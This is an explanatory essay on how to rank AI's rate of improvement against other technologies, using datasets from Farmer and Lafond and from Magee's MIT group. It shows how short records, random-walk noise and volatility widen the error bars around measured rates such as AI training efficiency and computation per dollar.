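# Ranking AI's rate of improvement against other technologies: short records, survivorship bias and the uncertainty of the rank

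## Improvement rates and the datasets that compare them

Researchers often compare technologies by how fast they improve, and the differences are large. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, while coal, after inflation, costs about what it did in 1890. These comparisons now include artificial intelligence (AI), which usually ranks at or near the top. The claim that AI improves faster than almost any other technology on record has become familiar.

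Ranking AI's rate of improvement against other technologies requires measuring how fast AI improves, taking similar measurements for the other technologies, and putting the results in order. The AI records cover a decade or less, some of the others cover more than a century, and nobody chose the technologies at random, so AI's rank has a margin of error, which a bare claim about the rank leaves out. The size of that margin depends on AI's rate of improvement, which technologies are on the list, and how many years of data there are for each.

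### The improvement rate

The improvement rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a technology's cost or performance, with a positive sign when the technology improves. For a record with only a starting value and an end value, the calculation is short:

rate = ln(cost at the start / cost at the end) / years in between

For performance, where bigger is better, the ratio goes the other way up. Solar power makes a good worked example. Farmer and Lafond quote a price of $256 for a watt of solar capacity in 1956, about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, and 7.75 divided by 57 gives a rate of 0.136. (Since 1980 the rate has been nearer 0.10, so even here the choice of starting year matters.)

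Researchers with many observations can estimate the improvement rate in different ways. Farmer and Lafond estimate the average yearly change in log cost. The engineer Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead fits a straight line to the points on a logarithmic plot and takes its slope. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, write that line as an exponential, q = q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀)), where q is performance at time t, q₀ is performance at a reference time t₀, and k is the improvement rate.

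On a logarithmic scale, a technology that improves by the same percentage every year has a constant rate of improvement. When the cost of a unit halves, a dollar buys twice as many units, so the natural logarithm of cost falls by 0.69 and that of units per dollar rises by 0.69. The same ranking can therefore include a series in dollars per transistor and one in lumens per lamp.

A log rate r converts into a factor per year (e^r), a yearly gain in performance (e^r − 1), a yearly fall in cost (1 − e^−r) and a doubling time in years (0.693 / r):

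| Log rate | Factor per year | Yearly gain in performance | Equivalent yearly fall in cost | Time to double performance or halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 2% | 2% | 35 years |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 6.9 years |
| 0.35 | 1.41 | 41% | 29% | 2 years |
| 0.50 | 1.65 | 65% | 39% | 1.4 years |
| 0.84 | 2.3 | 132% | 57% | 10 months |
| 1.29 | 3.6 | 264% | 73% | 196 days |
| 2.84 | 17 | about 1,600% | 94% | 89 days |

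The last two rows correspond to doubling times that researchers have published for AI. At slow rates all the forms agree, but at higher rates they differ, so it matters which of several meanings "percent a year" has. The MIT group reports k itself as a percentage. Its 65.1% for data transmission through optical fibre is therefore a log rate of 0.651, which means that performance grows by 92% a year. Farmer and Lafond describe Moore's law (the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years) as an annual rate of about 40%. That is ordinary compound growth, and its log rate is 0.35.

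Copying annual gains and the MIT group's log rates into one list puts some technologies in the wrong order. Moore's law, at an annual gain of 41%, would rank above light-emitting diodes, at the MIT group's 36.2%, although the diodes improve slightly faster on the log scale (0.362 against 0.347). The distortion is much larger at the speeds reported for AI. A doubling every 196 days is a gain of 264% a year, which looks like four times the 65.1% for optical fibre but is only about twice as fast on the log scale (1.29 against 0.651).

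### Rank and percentile

A technology's rank is one plus the number of technologies on the list with a higher improvement rate, so rank 1 is the fastest-improving. Its percentile is the share of the other technologies on the list that improve more slowly.

Rank and percentile don't show how much faster one technology improves than another. The technology ranked first can be improving slightly faster than the second or ten times as fast. Both measures also depend on which other technologies are in the list. Adding ten slow technologies leaves a fast one's rank unchanged but raises its percentile, while adding one very fast technology moves everything below it down a place. A claim that a technology improves "faster than 95% of technologies" therefore depends partly on which technologies had data available.

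### Two collections of rates

Béla Nagy and collaborators built the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost histories at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 technologies from it, with yearly data over spans of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor. They chose this measure because it exists for many different technologies, but they warn that no single number can capture performance. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity and a size as well as a price, and a transistor in a modern circuit may behave quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier decades.

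Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database, removed near-duplicates and added a few other series, for a total of 66 technologies. By the industry labels in their table, 43 of these are chemicals, a label that includes metals such as aluminium and magnesium. Another ten are energy technologies, four are consumer goods, four are foods, four are kinds of hardware, and one is DNA sequencing. The unit problem affects this dataset too. Television sets became dramatically better, so the price per set understates their improvement. The problem is smaller for electricity because a kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy, though making electricity cleaner and safer also costs money.

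Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant fall in cost for 13 of the 66 technologies and dropped those from their forecasting tests. Crude oil is one of the 13. Nuclear electricity is another, and it became more expensive at a log rate of about 0.13 a year.

Magee's group at MIT instead measures the performance of technological domains. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define a domain as a set of artefacts that use a specific body of knowledge to achieve a specific function. Incandescent lamps and light-emitting diodes both produce light, but they count as two domains because they rely on different scientific knowledge. For each domain the group constructs a measure of performance, usually relative to a constraint such as money, weight or volume. Examples are watts per dollar for solar panels, watt-hours per kilogram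 for batteries and megabits per cubic centimetre for magnetic disks. A few measures, such as the number of transistors on a chip, have no constraint.

Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, count 71 such metrics for 28 domains, so a domain can have more than one rate. Combustion engines improved at 0.057 a year in watts per kilogram and piston engines at 0.071 in watts per dollar, which are similar rates. The choice of metric matters much more for electrical data transmission, which improved at 0.143 a year in transmission speed per dollar but at 0.359 in the raw speed of the internet's backbone lines, measured over a later period.

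The exponential form itself holds up well. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, tested the fit between log performance and time and found it to be of high quality in all 28 domains. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, later published the data with one metric per domain. They added permanent magnets and hybrid corn, the second from work by Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, who had put the yearly gain in yield at 1.2 to 2.4%. The published file holds 398 observations, or about 13 per domain. (There is also a much longer list, of 1,757 domains, for which Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated the rates from patents.)

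### How long the records are

Most of the series in these collections cover much less than fifty years. In Farmer and Lafond's table, 43 of the 66 technologies have fewer than 20 yearly observations, and the median is 16. Only eight have 30 or more, and only one, the price of milk in the United States, has more than 40, with 79. The published MIT series are longer, with a median span of 35 years, but only eight of the 30 cover fifty years or more, and four cover a century.

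Of the longest series in the two collections, the milk series comes from Farmer and Lafond, the piston engine series from Woo and Magee, and the others from Triulzi and Magee.

| Technology | Measure | Span | Data points | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical data transmission | speed per dollar | 1858–1983 | 10 | 0.143 |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 11 | 0.031 |
| Incandescent lighting | light per dollar | 1883–1990 | 9 | 0.045 |
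| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 24 | 0.057 |
| Electrical power transmission | power times distance | 1889–1983 | 10 | 0.149 |
| Permanent magnets | energy per volume | 1917–2008 | 18 | 0.048 |
| Milk (US) | price | 79 yearly values | 79 | 0.02 |
| Piston engines | watts per dollar | 1896–1971 | 22 | 0.071 |

The old series contain few measurements, with nine for incandescent lighting over 107 years and ten for electrical data transmission over 125. None of the technologies in these series improved quickly.

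A published rate may not cover all the years of data listed for a technology, even when the data go back a century. Triulzi and Magee fitted their rates only to record-breaking observations and, where a long series allowed it, only to those after 1976, to match patent data that start in that year. Their rate of 0.057 for combustion engines therefore may not summarise the full 106 years in the table. This matters most for wireless data transmission. Woo and Magee give a rate of 0.26 for 1946 to 2009, while Triulzi and Magee give 0.504 for a series that they date from 1970 to 2009. Both measure kilobits per second and list 15 data points. Wireless ranks second among the 28 domains at 0.504 but would rank twelfth at 0.26.

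Computing has improved quickly over a long period, and the economist William Nordhaus assembled the record. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers about a century and a half and finds that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard. His earlier paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put growth since 1900 at a compound rate of 30 to 35% a year, or 0.26 to 0.30 on the log scale.

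That average covers two very different periods. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In the century before the war, computing improved perhaps tenfold, a log rate of 0.023, which is about the same as the rate for milk. Even if all of that tenfold gain came after 1900, computing must have improved by a factor of at least 100 billion in the some 55 years after the war, a rate of roughly 0.45. The two centuries in the title therefore include about half a century of fast progress. Studies of computer prices cover even shorter periods, and Nordhaus reports that the more recent ones found declines of 25 to 45% a year, or 0.29 to 0.60 on the log scale.

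The fastest technologies in the two collections also have short records. DNA sequencing, at the top of Farmer and Lafond's table, has 13 yearly observations. Optical data transmission, at the top of the MIT list, covers 1988 to 2002. Nobody doubts that AI improves faster than milk or electric motors, even though its record is shorter than theirs. Its serious competitors for the top places mostly have short records too.

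### The spread of rates

Farmer and Lafond's table has a cliff in it. Five technologies improved very fast:

| Technology | Log rate | Yearly observations |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 13 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 20 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 38 |
| DRAM (computer working memory) | 0.45 | 37 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 13 |

The next fastest is polyester fibre, at 0.12, and no technology falls between 0.12 and 0.36. After polyester comes a cluster at about 0.10 that includes solar modules, and the rest range down to zero and below. All five of the fast technologies belong to information hardware or genomics. Nagy and colleagues stress that information technologies are not special in following an exponential, since beer production does too, only more slowly.

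There is a gap in the rates between 0.13 and 0.35. A new technology anywhere in that gap would rank sixth, so its measured rate could be wrong by a factor of two without changing its rank. Above 0.36 the rates are closer together, and an error of 0.1 can move a technology past one or two competitors. Any new technology with a rate above 0.84 would rank first.

Improvement rates decline more gradually down the MIT list. Its original 28 domains run from 0.031 for electric motors to 0.651 for optical data transmission. Thirteen of them are at 0.24 or higher, six lie between 0.12 and 0.16, and nine are below 0.10. A technology that improves at 0.30 a year would rank sixth if it joined Farmer and Lafond's 66, ahead of 92% of them, but eleventh if it joined the 28 MIT domains, ahead of 64%. The ranks differ because Farmer and Lafond's list includes many chemicals, while the MIT list includes many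 technologies from electronics, data storage and medical imaging.

The two collections also sometimes give different rates for the same technology. Their rates for solar panels are close (0.10 and 0.095), but for wind power the cost of Danish turbines gives 0.04, while the MIT group's power per dollar gives 0.092. The difference is most extreme for DNA sequencing, which leads Farmer and Lafond's table at 0.84 but ranks eleventh in the MIT collection at 0.293, based on seven observations of base pairs per dollar between 1970 and 2004. A claim that a technology improves "faster than DNA sequencing" could therefore refer to either rate.

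Taken at face value, a doubling every 196 days is faster than any entry in either collection, since its log rate of 1.29 is 50% higher than that of the fastest entry. But the collections list final figures, and some of these rates looked very different earlier. Woo and Magee recalculated the rates of their domains over shorter periods that all begin with the first observation. For computed tomography (CT), the X-ray technique that produces cross-sections of the body, the log rate was 1.81 from 1971 to 1976, 0.85 when the period is extended to 1985, and 0.37 over the full record to 2006. A ranking drawn up in 1976 would have put CT first by a wide margin, and ahead of an AI that doubles every 196 days. The rate for magnetic resonance imaging rose instead, from 0.27 for the years to 1996 to 0.48 for the years to 2006. These cases suggest that an early rate can be far too high or far too low,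 but across the 18 products that Woo and Magee compared, the early and later rates did not differ systematically (p = 0.91).

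## What a short record can establish about a rate

If a technology's measured rate of improvement falls as the record gets longer, as it did for CT scanners, the technology may have slowed down or its first few years may have been lucky. How much luck can affect the measured rate depends on the length of the record, the volatility of the technology, and how much of a shock (a random change in cost in one year) persists in later years. The last factor can change the size of the effect more than tenfold.

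The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. Here the true value is the drift, the long-run average yearly change in log cost. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval. If history were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drift.

### Two models of a noisy exponential

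Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, and let r be the drift, written as a positive number when the cost falls. If the cost fell by exactly the same percentage every year, y_t would equal y_0 − r·t, and any two observations would reveal r. Real costs wobble. The trend-stationary model puts the wobble around a fixed line:

y_t = y_0 − r·t + e_t

Here e_t is the deviation from the line in year t. It has a standard deviation of σ, and each year's deviation has nothing to do with the last. The random walk with drift puts the wobble into the yearly change instead:

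y_t = y_(t−1) − r + n_t

where n_t is the shock in year t and its standard deviation is the volatility, K. Since y_(t−1) contains the previous year's shock, and y_(t−2) the one before that, the equation unrolls back to the start:

y_t = y_0 − r·t + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t

The cost in year ten contains one shock if costs follow a fixed line and ten if they follow a random walk. Suppose a shortage raises the cost by 20% in year three. On a fixed line, the expected cost in year four is what it would have been without the shortage. In a random walk, the cost resumes its usual decline from a level 20% higher, and only later shocks, which are as likely to raise the cost as to lower it, can cancel the increase.

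The choice between a fixed line and a random walk changes the forecast for solar power. Nagy and colleagues fitted a fixed line to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. Costs rose in the last few years of that record, which they attribute to more expensive materials and other effects, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year, back toward the line. A random walk would have started from the high cost of 2009. They mention this alternative but kept the fixed line because earlier researchers had presented these laws that way and because its errors were more stable. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for nearly the same data, partly because it gave better forecasts on average.

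### The standard error under each model

Under the fixed line, the natural estimate of r is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Points near the middle of the record say little about a slope and points near the ends say a lot, so the standard error is σ divided by the square root of the summed squared distances from the middle date. For n evenly spaced points over T years, the average squared distance is about T²/12. The sum is about nT²/12, and so

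standard error ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

The standard error of an estimated rate is inversely proportional to the length of the record, but only to the square root of the number of data points. Doubling the length therefore helps more than doubling the number of points. With one observation a year, doubling the length also doubles the number of points, so it divides the standard error by about 2.8.

For the random walk, the natural estimate is the average yearly change. To get it, one adds up all the yearly changes and divides by T. But in the sum (y_0 − y_1) + (y_1 − y_2) + … every value except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is (y_0 − y_T) / T, the same two-point calculation that gave 0.136 for solar power since 1956. Its error is the sum of T shocks divided by T. The variances of independent shocks add up to TK², so the sum has a standard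 deviation of K√T, and dividing by T gives

standard error = K / √T

The number of data points has disappeared from the formula. The record must be four times as long to halve the error. With σ and K both set to 0.3, the formulas give:

| Record | Standard error, fixed line | Standard error, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 11 data points | 0.03 | 0.095 |
| 10 years, 200 data points | 0.007 | 0.095 |
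| 40 years, 41 data points | 0.004 | 0.047 |

AI's performance records cover few years but many models. If developers release two hundred models in ten years and performance follows a random walk, the 198 models between the first and the last add nothing to the estimate of the drift, and yearly data would do just as well.

Merton (1980) derived this result for stock returns in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*. The accuracy of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the period, so observing returns more often within that period doesn't improve it. The accuracy of a volatility estimate, however, depends almost entirely on the number of observations. Merton calculated that the standard error of a variance estimate is about nineteen times as large with annual data as with daily data.

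His own numbers show how slowly an estimate of an average becomes precise. Between 1926 and 1978 the American stock market beat Treasury bills by about 8.15% a year, and its average annual standard deviation was 20.4%. Dividing 20.4 by the square root of 52 gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so even half a century of very good data leaves a 95% interval of roughly 2.6% to 13.7% a year.

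Real AI data differ from a pure random walk because each model's score also contains measurement error, so a single first or last model gives an imprecise estimate of where the technology stood at the time. Extra models near the two ends improve those estimates, which gives a crowded record an advantage. But they can't bring the standard error below K/√T, because that part of the error comes from random variation in progress between the two dates.

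Short records are also fragile because their rates depend on the end points. In Farmer and Lafond's table, laser diodes have 13 yearly observations and a rate of 0.36. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, took most of their data from the same source but left out years without production figures. Their laser diode series has 12 observations and a rate of 0.293. The price must have fallen by a factor of about three in the missing year. Similarly, when Merton dropped three years from a sixteen-year sample, his regression estimate of a constant excess return changed by 44%.

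### Why short series cannot tell the two models apart

Many published rates, including those of Magee's group at MIT, come from straight lines fitted to log data. If the data follow a random walk, the fitted slope is still a fairly good estimate. Its efficiency is 5/6 that of the end-point estimate, so its true standard error is about 10% larger (Canjels and Watson, 1994, *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*).

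When the record follows a random walk, standard regression software understates the standard error of the slope by a factor of about 1.22√n. The points typically stray from their best-fitting line by about K√(T/15), and the software treats this straying as σ, assumes that the deviations are independent, and divides by √n. The reported standard error is too small by a factor of about four with 11 yearly points and about seventeen with 200 points over the same ten years, so a densely sampled record makes the slope look far more precise than it is.

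Geodesists have the same trouble when they measure the slow movements of satellite positioning stations from daily or weekly positions. *Methods for rapidly estimating velocity precision from GNSS time series* (2020) compared shortcut methods with a rigorous one on simulated data and on records from 190 stations. For random-walk noise, two widely used shortcuts understated the uncertainty of the rate by a factor of 3 to 5.

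A close fit to an exponential trend does not mean that the rate is precisely measured. If a random walk with the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond give for DNA sequencing (0.84 and 0.83) runs for 12 years, a straight line will typically account for about 94% of the variation in the result. Yet the true drift could be less than half the measured one, as the worked intervals below show. The good exponential fits that Magee's group found in all 28 of its domains are therefore evidence that exponential growth is a fair description of the past, but they give little information about how precise the rates are.

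In a short record, a random walk and a trend-stationary series can look alike, which makes it hard to test which model is right and choose the matching formula. With centuries of data the test would be easy, because a random walk wanders ever further from any line while a trend-stationary series keeps returning to its line. Between the two lies a continuum, described by the fraction ρ of each year's deviation from the line that survives into the next year. With ρ = 0 the scatter is independent, and with ρ = 1 the series is a random walk. At ρ = 0.9 a deviation takes between six and seven years to halve. Such a technology eventually returns to its line, but a ten-year record would show at most one or two excursions, and nobody could tell whether the last one would reverse.

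Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that standard tests on a fitted regression discriminate poorly between a fixed trend and a random walk, though they found the Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures the correlation between successive residuals, more useful. Perron and Shiller, in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, calculated that for a wide range of cases, how often tests detect a departure from a random walk depends more on the span of the data in years than on the number of observations. Data on two hundred AI models from a single decade therefore help little in choosing between a trend and a random walk, just as they help little in estimating the drift.

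Farmer and Lafond say that most of their series are much too short for these tests to be effective. Lafond and colleagues had the same problem when they related the cost of 51 technologies to cumulative production instead of time. They did not test rigorously because the tests have uncertain properties in small samples. But in about half the cases the fixed relationship showed signs of a spurious fit, and their other checks generally favoured working with yearly changes.

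If costs scattered independently around a fixed line, they would usually fall after an unusually expensive year and rise after an unusually cheap one, so successive yearly changes would be strongly negatively correlated. Only five of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, including Japanese beer, show the extreme negative value this implies, and none of the five has more than 18 observations. Farmer and Lafond regard those values, along with three at the opposite extreme, as probable estimation failures. Of the other 45 technologies, 35 have positive autocorrelation. This is weak evidence about any single technology, but fairly good evidence that the costs of most of them do not scatter independently around a line.

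Choosing the wrong model also has lopsided effects. If the data follow a fixed line with independent scatter, the random-walk formula overstates the error of the end-point estimate by a factor of √T, or about three for a ten-year record. If the data follow a random walk, regression understates the error, and the understatement grows with the number of data points. Canjels and Watson warn that methods built for stationary deviations give intervals that are much too narrow even when the deviations are stationary, if they die out slowly. They developed intervals that allow for not knowing ρ and applied them to the growth of income per person since the Second World War. The intervals were wide for most of the 128 countries they studied.

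The test in *Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component* (2009) also does not require choosing between the models in advance. It estimates from the data what fraction of a deviation survives, and sets that fraction to exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough to 1. This suits a long series, but in a ten-year record the estimate is very uncertain, and so is the decision to set it to 1. For records this short, the random-walk formula is the sensible default.

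### Corrections for estimated volatility and autocorrelation

K/√T would fully describe the uncertainty in the rate if researchers knew K. But they estimate K from the same few yearly changes that gave them the rate, and if those changes happen to vary little, the estimate of K is too low and the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of a 95% interval with a multiplier that depends on the number of yearly changes: 2.03 for 37 changes, 2.20 for 12, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. With three changes it is 4.30, and with two it is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. The correction is small for a decade of data but large for the two or three years that some AI trends cover.

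The other correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to precede another good year. Farmer and Lafond model it by letting part of each shock repeat in the following year:

yearly change in log cost = −r + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

where v_t is the fresh shock and θ is the share that comes back a year later. A shock of size v moves the cost by (1 + θ)v in the end. The standard deviation of the yearly changes, which is what researchers measure as K, is only √(1 + θ²) times the standard deviation of v. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of

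(1 + θ) / √(1 + θ²)

when the record is long, and by slightly less when it is short. Lafond and colleagues give the square of this expression as an approximate factor for the variance of forecast errors.

Estimates of θ for single technologies vary widely because the series are so short, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for every technology. A weighted average of the individual estimates is 0.25, which raises the standard error by 21%. But forecasts that assumed this value had larger errors than expected, and Farmer and Lafond needed θ = 0.63 to match the observed errors. At 0.63, the standard error is 38% larger in a long record and 35% larger with 12 yearly changes. Lafond and colleagues, whose model uses cumulative production, settled on 0.19, which raises the standard error by 17%.

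Part of the autocorrelation probably comes from how the yearly figures were calculated. Many are averages over the year, and Farmer and Lafond note that averaging alone can make the changes in a random walk look correlated. Averaging a continuous random walk over each year gives successive changes a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. The individual estimates also average 0.27 once the eight extreme values are excluded. Because averaging removes a third of the variance of the yearly changes, the correction is still needed to restore it.

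Averaging can't explain 0.63, though. The higher value might reflect real persistence, with good years tending to follow good years. It might also compensate for other faults in the model, since a drift that changed over the years would enlarge forecast errors too. The higher value is the more cautious allowance for everything the simple random walk leaves out, and Farmer and Lafond use it in their forecast for solar panels.

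### Three worked intervals

Solar panels have a rate of 0.10 in Farmer and Lafond's table, a volatility of 0.15, and 34 yearly observations, which make 33 yearly changes. Dividing 0.15 by √33 gives a standard error of 0.026. The Student t multiplier for 33 changes is 2.04, so the margin is 0.053 and the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. Transistors and DNA sequencing go the same way:

| Technology | Rate | K | Yearly changes | Standard error | 95% interval | 95% interval with θ = 0.63 |
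|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 0.026 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 0.039 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 0.240 | 0.31 to 1.37 | 0.13 to 1.55 |

Farmer and Lafond warn that their formulas for autocorrelated data are only approximate for short series, so the last interval for DNA sequencing is rougher than the others.

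Transistors are the best case, with 37 years of fairly steady progress and an interval of about 14 to 20 months for the time their cost takes to halve. Solar panels have nearly as long a record, but the volatility of their cost is larger than its drift, and the interval for their halving time is four and a half to almost fifteen years.

The interval for DNA sequencing is by far the widest, running from a drift of 0.31, which means a halving every 27 months, to 1.37, which means a halving every six months. The interval for transistors fits entirely inside it, so 12 yearly changes don't establish that sequencing has the higher drift, even though its measured rate is two-thirds higher. The wider interval includes the MIT collection's much lower rate for sequencing, 0.293, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two sequencing rates.

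The same calculation, without the autocorrelation correction, gives the other three fast technologies in the table intervals of 0.43 to 0.73 (hard disk drives), 0.32 to 0.58 (computer working memory) and 0.18 to 0.54 (laser diodes). All five intervals include a drift of 0.5. The data rule out a rate as low as polyester fibre's 0.12 for any of the five, but they do little to establish their order.

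Farmer and Lafond used a one-sided version of this calculation, without autocorrelation, to decide which technologies were improving at all, and dropped 13 of their 66 as a result. Computing this kind of interval requires assuming that the drift stayed constant over the record. If the drift changed, the interval describes its average over those years. Researchers test separately whether rates persist, by forecasting years they already have data for. Merton pointed out that a longer record gives a better estimate of the drift but makes it harder to believe that the drift stayed constant.

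### Fast technologies are also volatile

The wide interval for DNA sequencing comes partly from its short record and partly from its volatility, which is more than three times that of transistors. High volatility is common among fast technologies. Across the 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × rate

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that the rate accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. The standard error of the slope is 0.04. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

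Part of the link between fast improvement and high volatility in short records is also mechanical, because a single year with a huge fall in cost raises both. Over T yearly changes, a jump of size J raises the measured rate by J/T and the measured volatility by roughly J/√T, which is the larger increase. With 12 changes and no other noise, one year in which costs fell by a factor of about 17 would be enough to produce a volatility of 0.83. A collection of short series will therefore contain some that look both fast and volatile because of one exceptional year.

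If volatility is about three-quarters of the rate, whatever the reason, the standard error is about 0.76 × rate / √T for a record of T years. The margin of error as a share of the rate then depends only on the length of the record. On this evidence, estimating a young technology's rate to a given relative precision takes about as many years of data if it improves quickly as if it improves slowly.

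| Record length | 95% margin as a share of the rate | The same with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | ±94% | ±124% |
| 10 years | ±54% | ±73% |
| 20 years | ±36% | ±48% |
| 40 years | ±24% | ±33% |

A typical fast technology with a ten-year record has a true drift between about half and one and a half times its measured rate. Five years of data can barely establish that it is improving. Narrowing the margin of error to 10% would take more than two centuries of data, even if the drift stayed constant.

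The fitted line also has weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond estimated it only on technologies whose improvement was statistically significant, which excludes slow, noisy ones. American corn, one of the 13 excluded, has a rate of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line predicts. At the fast end, the line is based on only five technologies, and they don't lie close to it. At a rate of 0.50 it predicts a volatility of 0.40, but transistors have 0.24. For DNA sequencing it predicts 0.66, and the actual figure is 0.83.

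AI's published doubling times convert to rates of 1.29 and 2.84, both beyond the range of the data. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same technologies, K ≈ 0.51 × rate^0.72, which fits somewhat less closely than the line (R² 0.73). The two nearly agree for slow technologies, and at a rate of 0.10 both give a volatility of about 0.10. At 1.29 the line gives 1.00 and the curve 0.61, so the standard error for a ten-year record would be 0.32 or 0.19. At 2.84 they give 2.2 and 1.1. AI could also be as steady for its speed as transistors have been, which would put its volatility at 1.29 nearer 0.6 than 1.0.

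## AI's measured rates and their error bars

AI's doubling times of 196 and 89 days both describe the same quantity, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. The trend line behind the 196 days starts in 2019, and the line behind the 89 days starts in 2024. Comparisons between AI and other technologies also use three other series: the computation that a dollar buys on an AI chip, the computation it takes to train a model to a given standard, and the price of using a model of a given standard. (The total computation that developers put into training has grown quickly too, but largely because they spend more on it, so it isn't an improvement rate.)

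Most of these rates have published intervals, but the intervals cover different sources of error, and none allows for a random walk.

### Computation per dollar

According to the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a model's calculations, that AI chips perform per dollar grows 30% a year. That is a log rate of 0.26, about half the rate for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's table. At that rate, a dollar buys about six times as many FLOP after seven years. The 30% figure may be too low, because newer chips also suit AI models better in ways that peak speed per dollar doesn't fully capture.

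The essay gives no interval for this figure. If the rate follows a random walk with the volatility typical for a technology's speed, a ten-year record leaves a margin of about 54%, or a range of 0.12 to 0.40.

### Training efficiency

Training efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, through better algorithms or better data. Ho et al. (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance fell by a factor of about three a year, a log rate of 1.10. In a review of such estimates, Epoch AI gives this one a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. That is 0.41 to 4.16 on the log scale, or a halving time of two to twenty months.

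Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised the central estimate to about six times a year. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Then they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

C = k · ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is the number of FLOP used to train it, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with ln F lower by Δb/k, so Δb/k is the annual log rate of improvement.

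Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Estimating k takes a set of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a log rate of 1.77, or a factor of about six. The answer depends heavily on the family:

| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
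|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50× (the required computation halves every nine weeks), or 0 to 3.9 on the log scale. Epoch's later review gives the range as 2× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to exclude them. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones raised their central estimate to about 9×.

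Each interval in the table comes from the ordinary standard error of the slope of b against time, which assumes independent errors around a straight line. If b follows a random walk, the intervals should be several times wider on the log scale.

Other estimates in Epoch's review have central values between 3× and 20× a year, and their error bars together run from about 1.1× to 300×. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so many of these estimates are fragile because they depend on a handful of models. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million× in a year. The review's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though its author says the guess might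 change from one day to the next.

There is also a dispute about what these estimates measure, because some algorithmic changes help more as developers use more computation. The main example is the move from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and co-authors, described in Epoch's review, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies their results to 2012 to 2023. Scale-dependent changes account for 2,700× of the total efficiency gain of 6,930×, which leaves about 2.6×. The log rate for those eleven years is therefore 0.80 with the scale-dependent gains and 0.09 without them.

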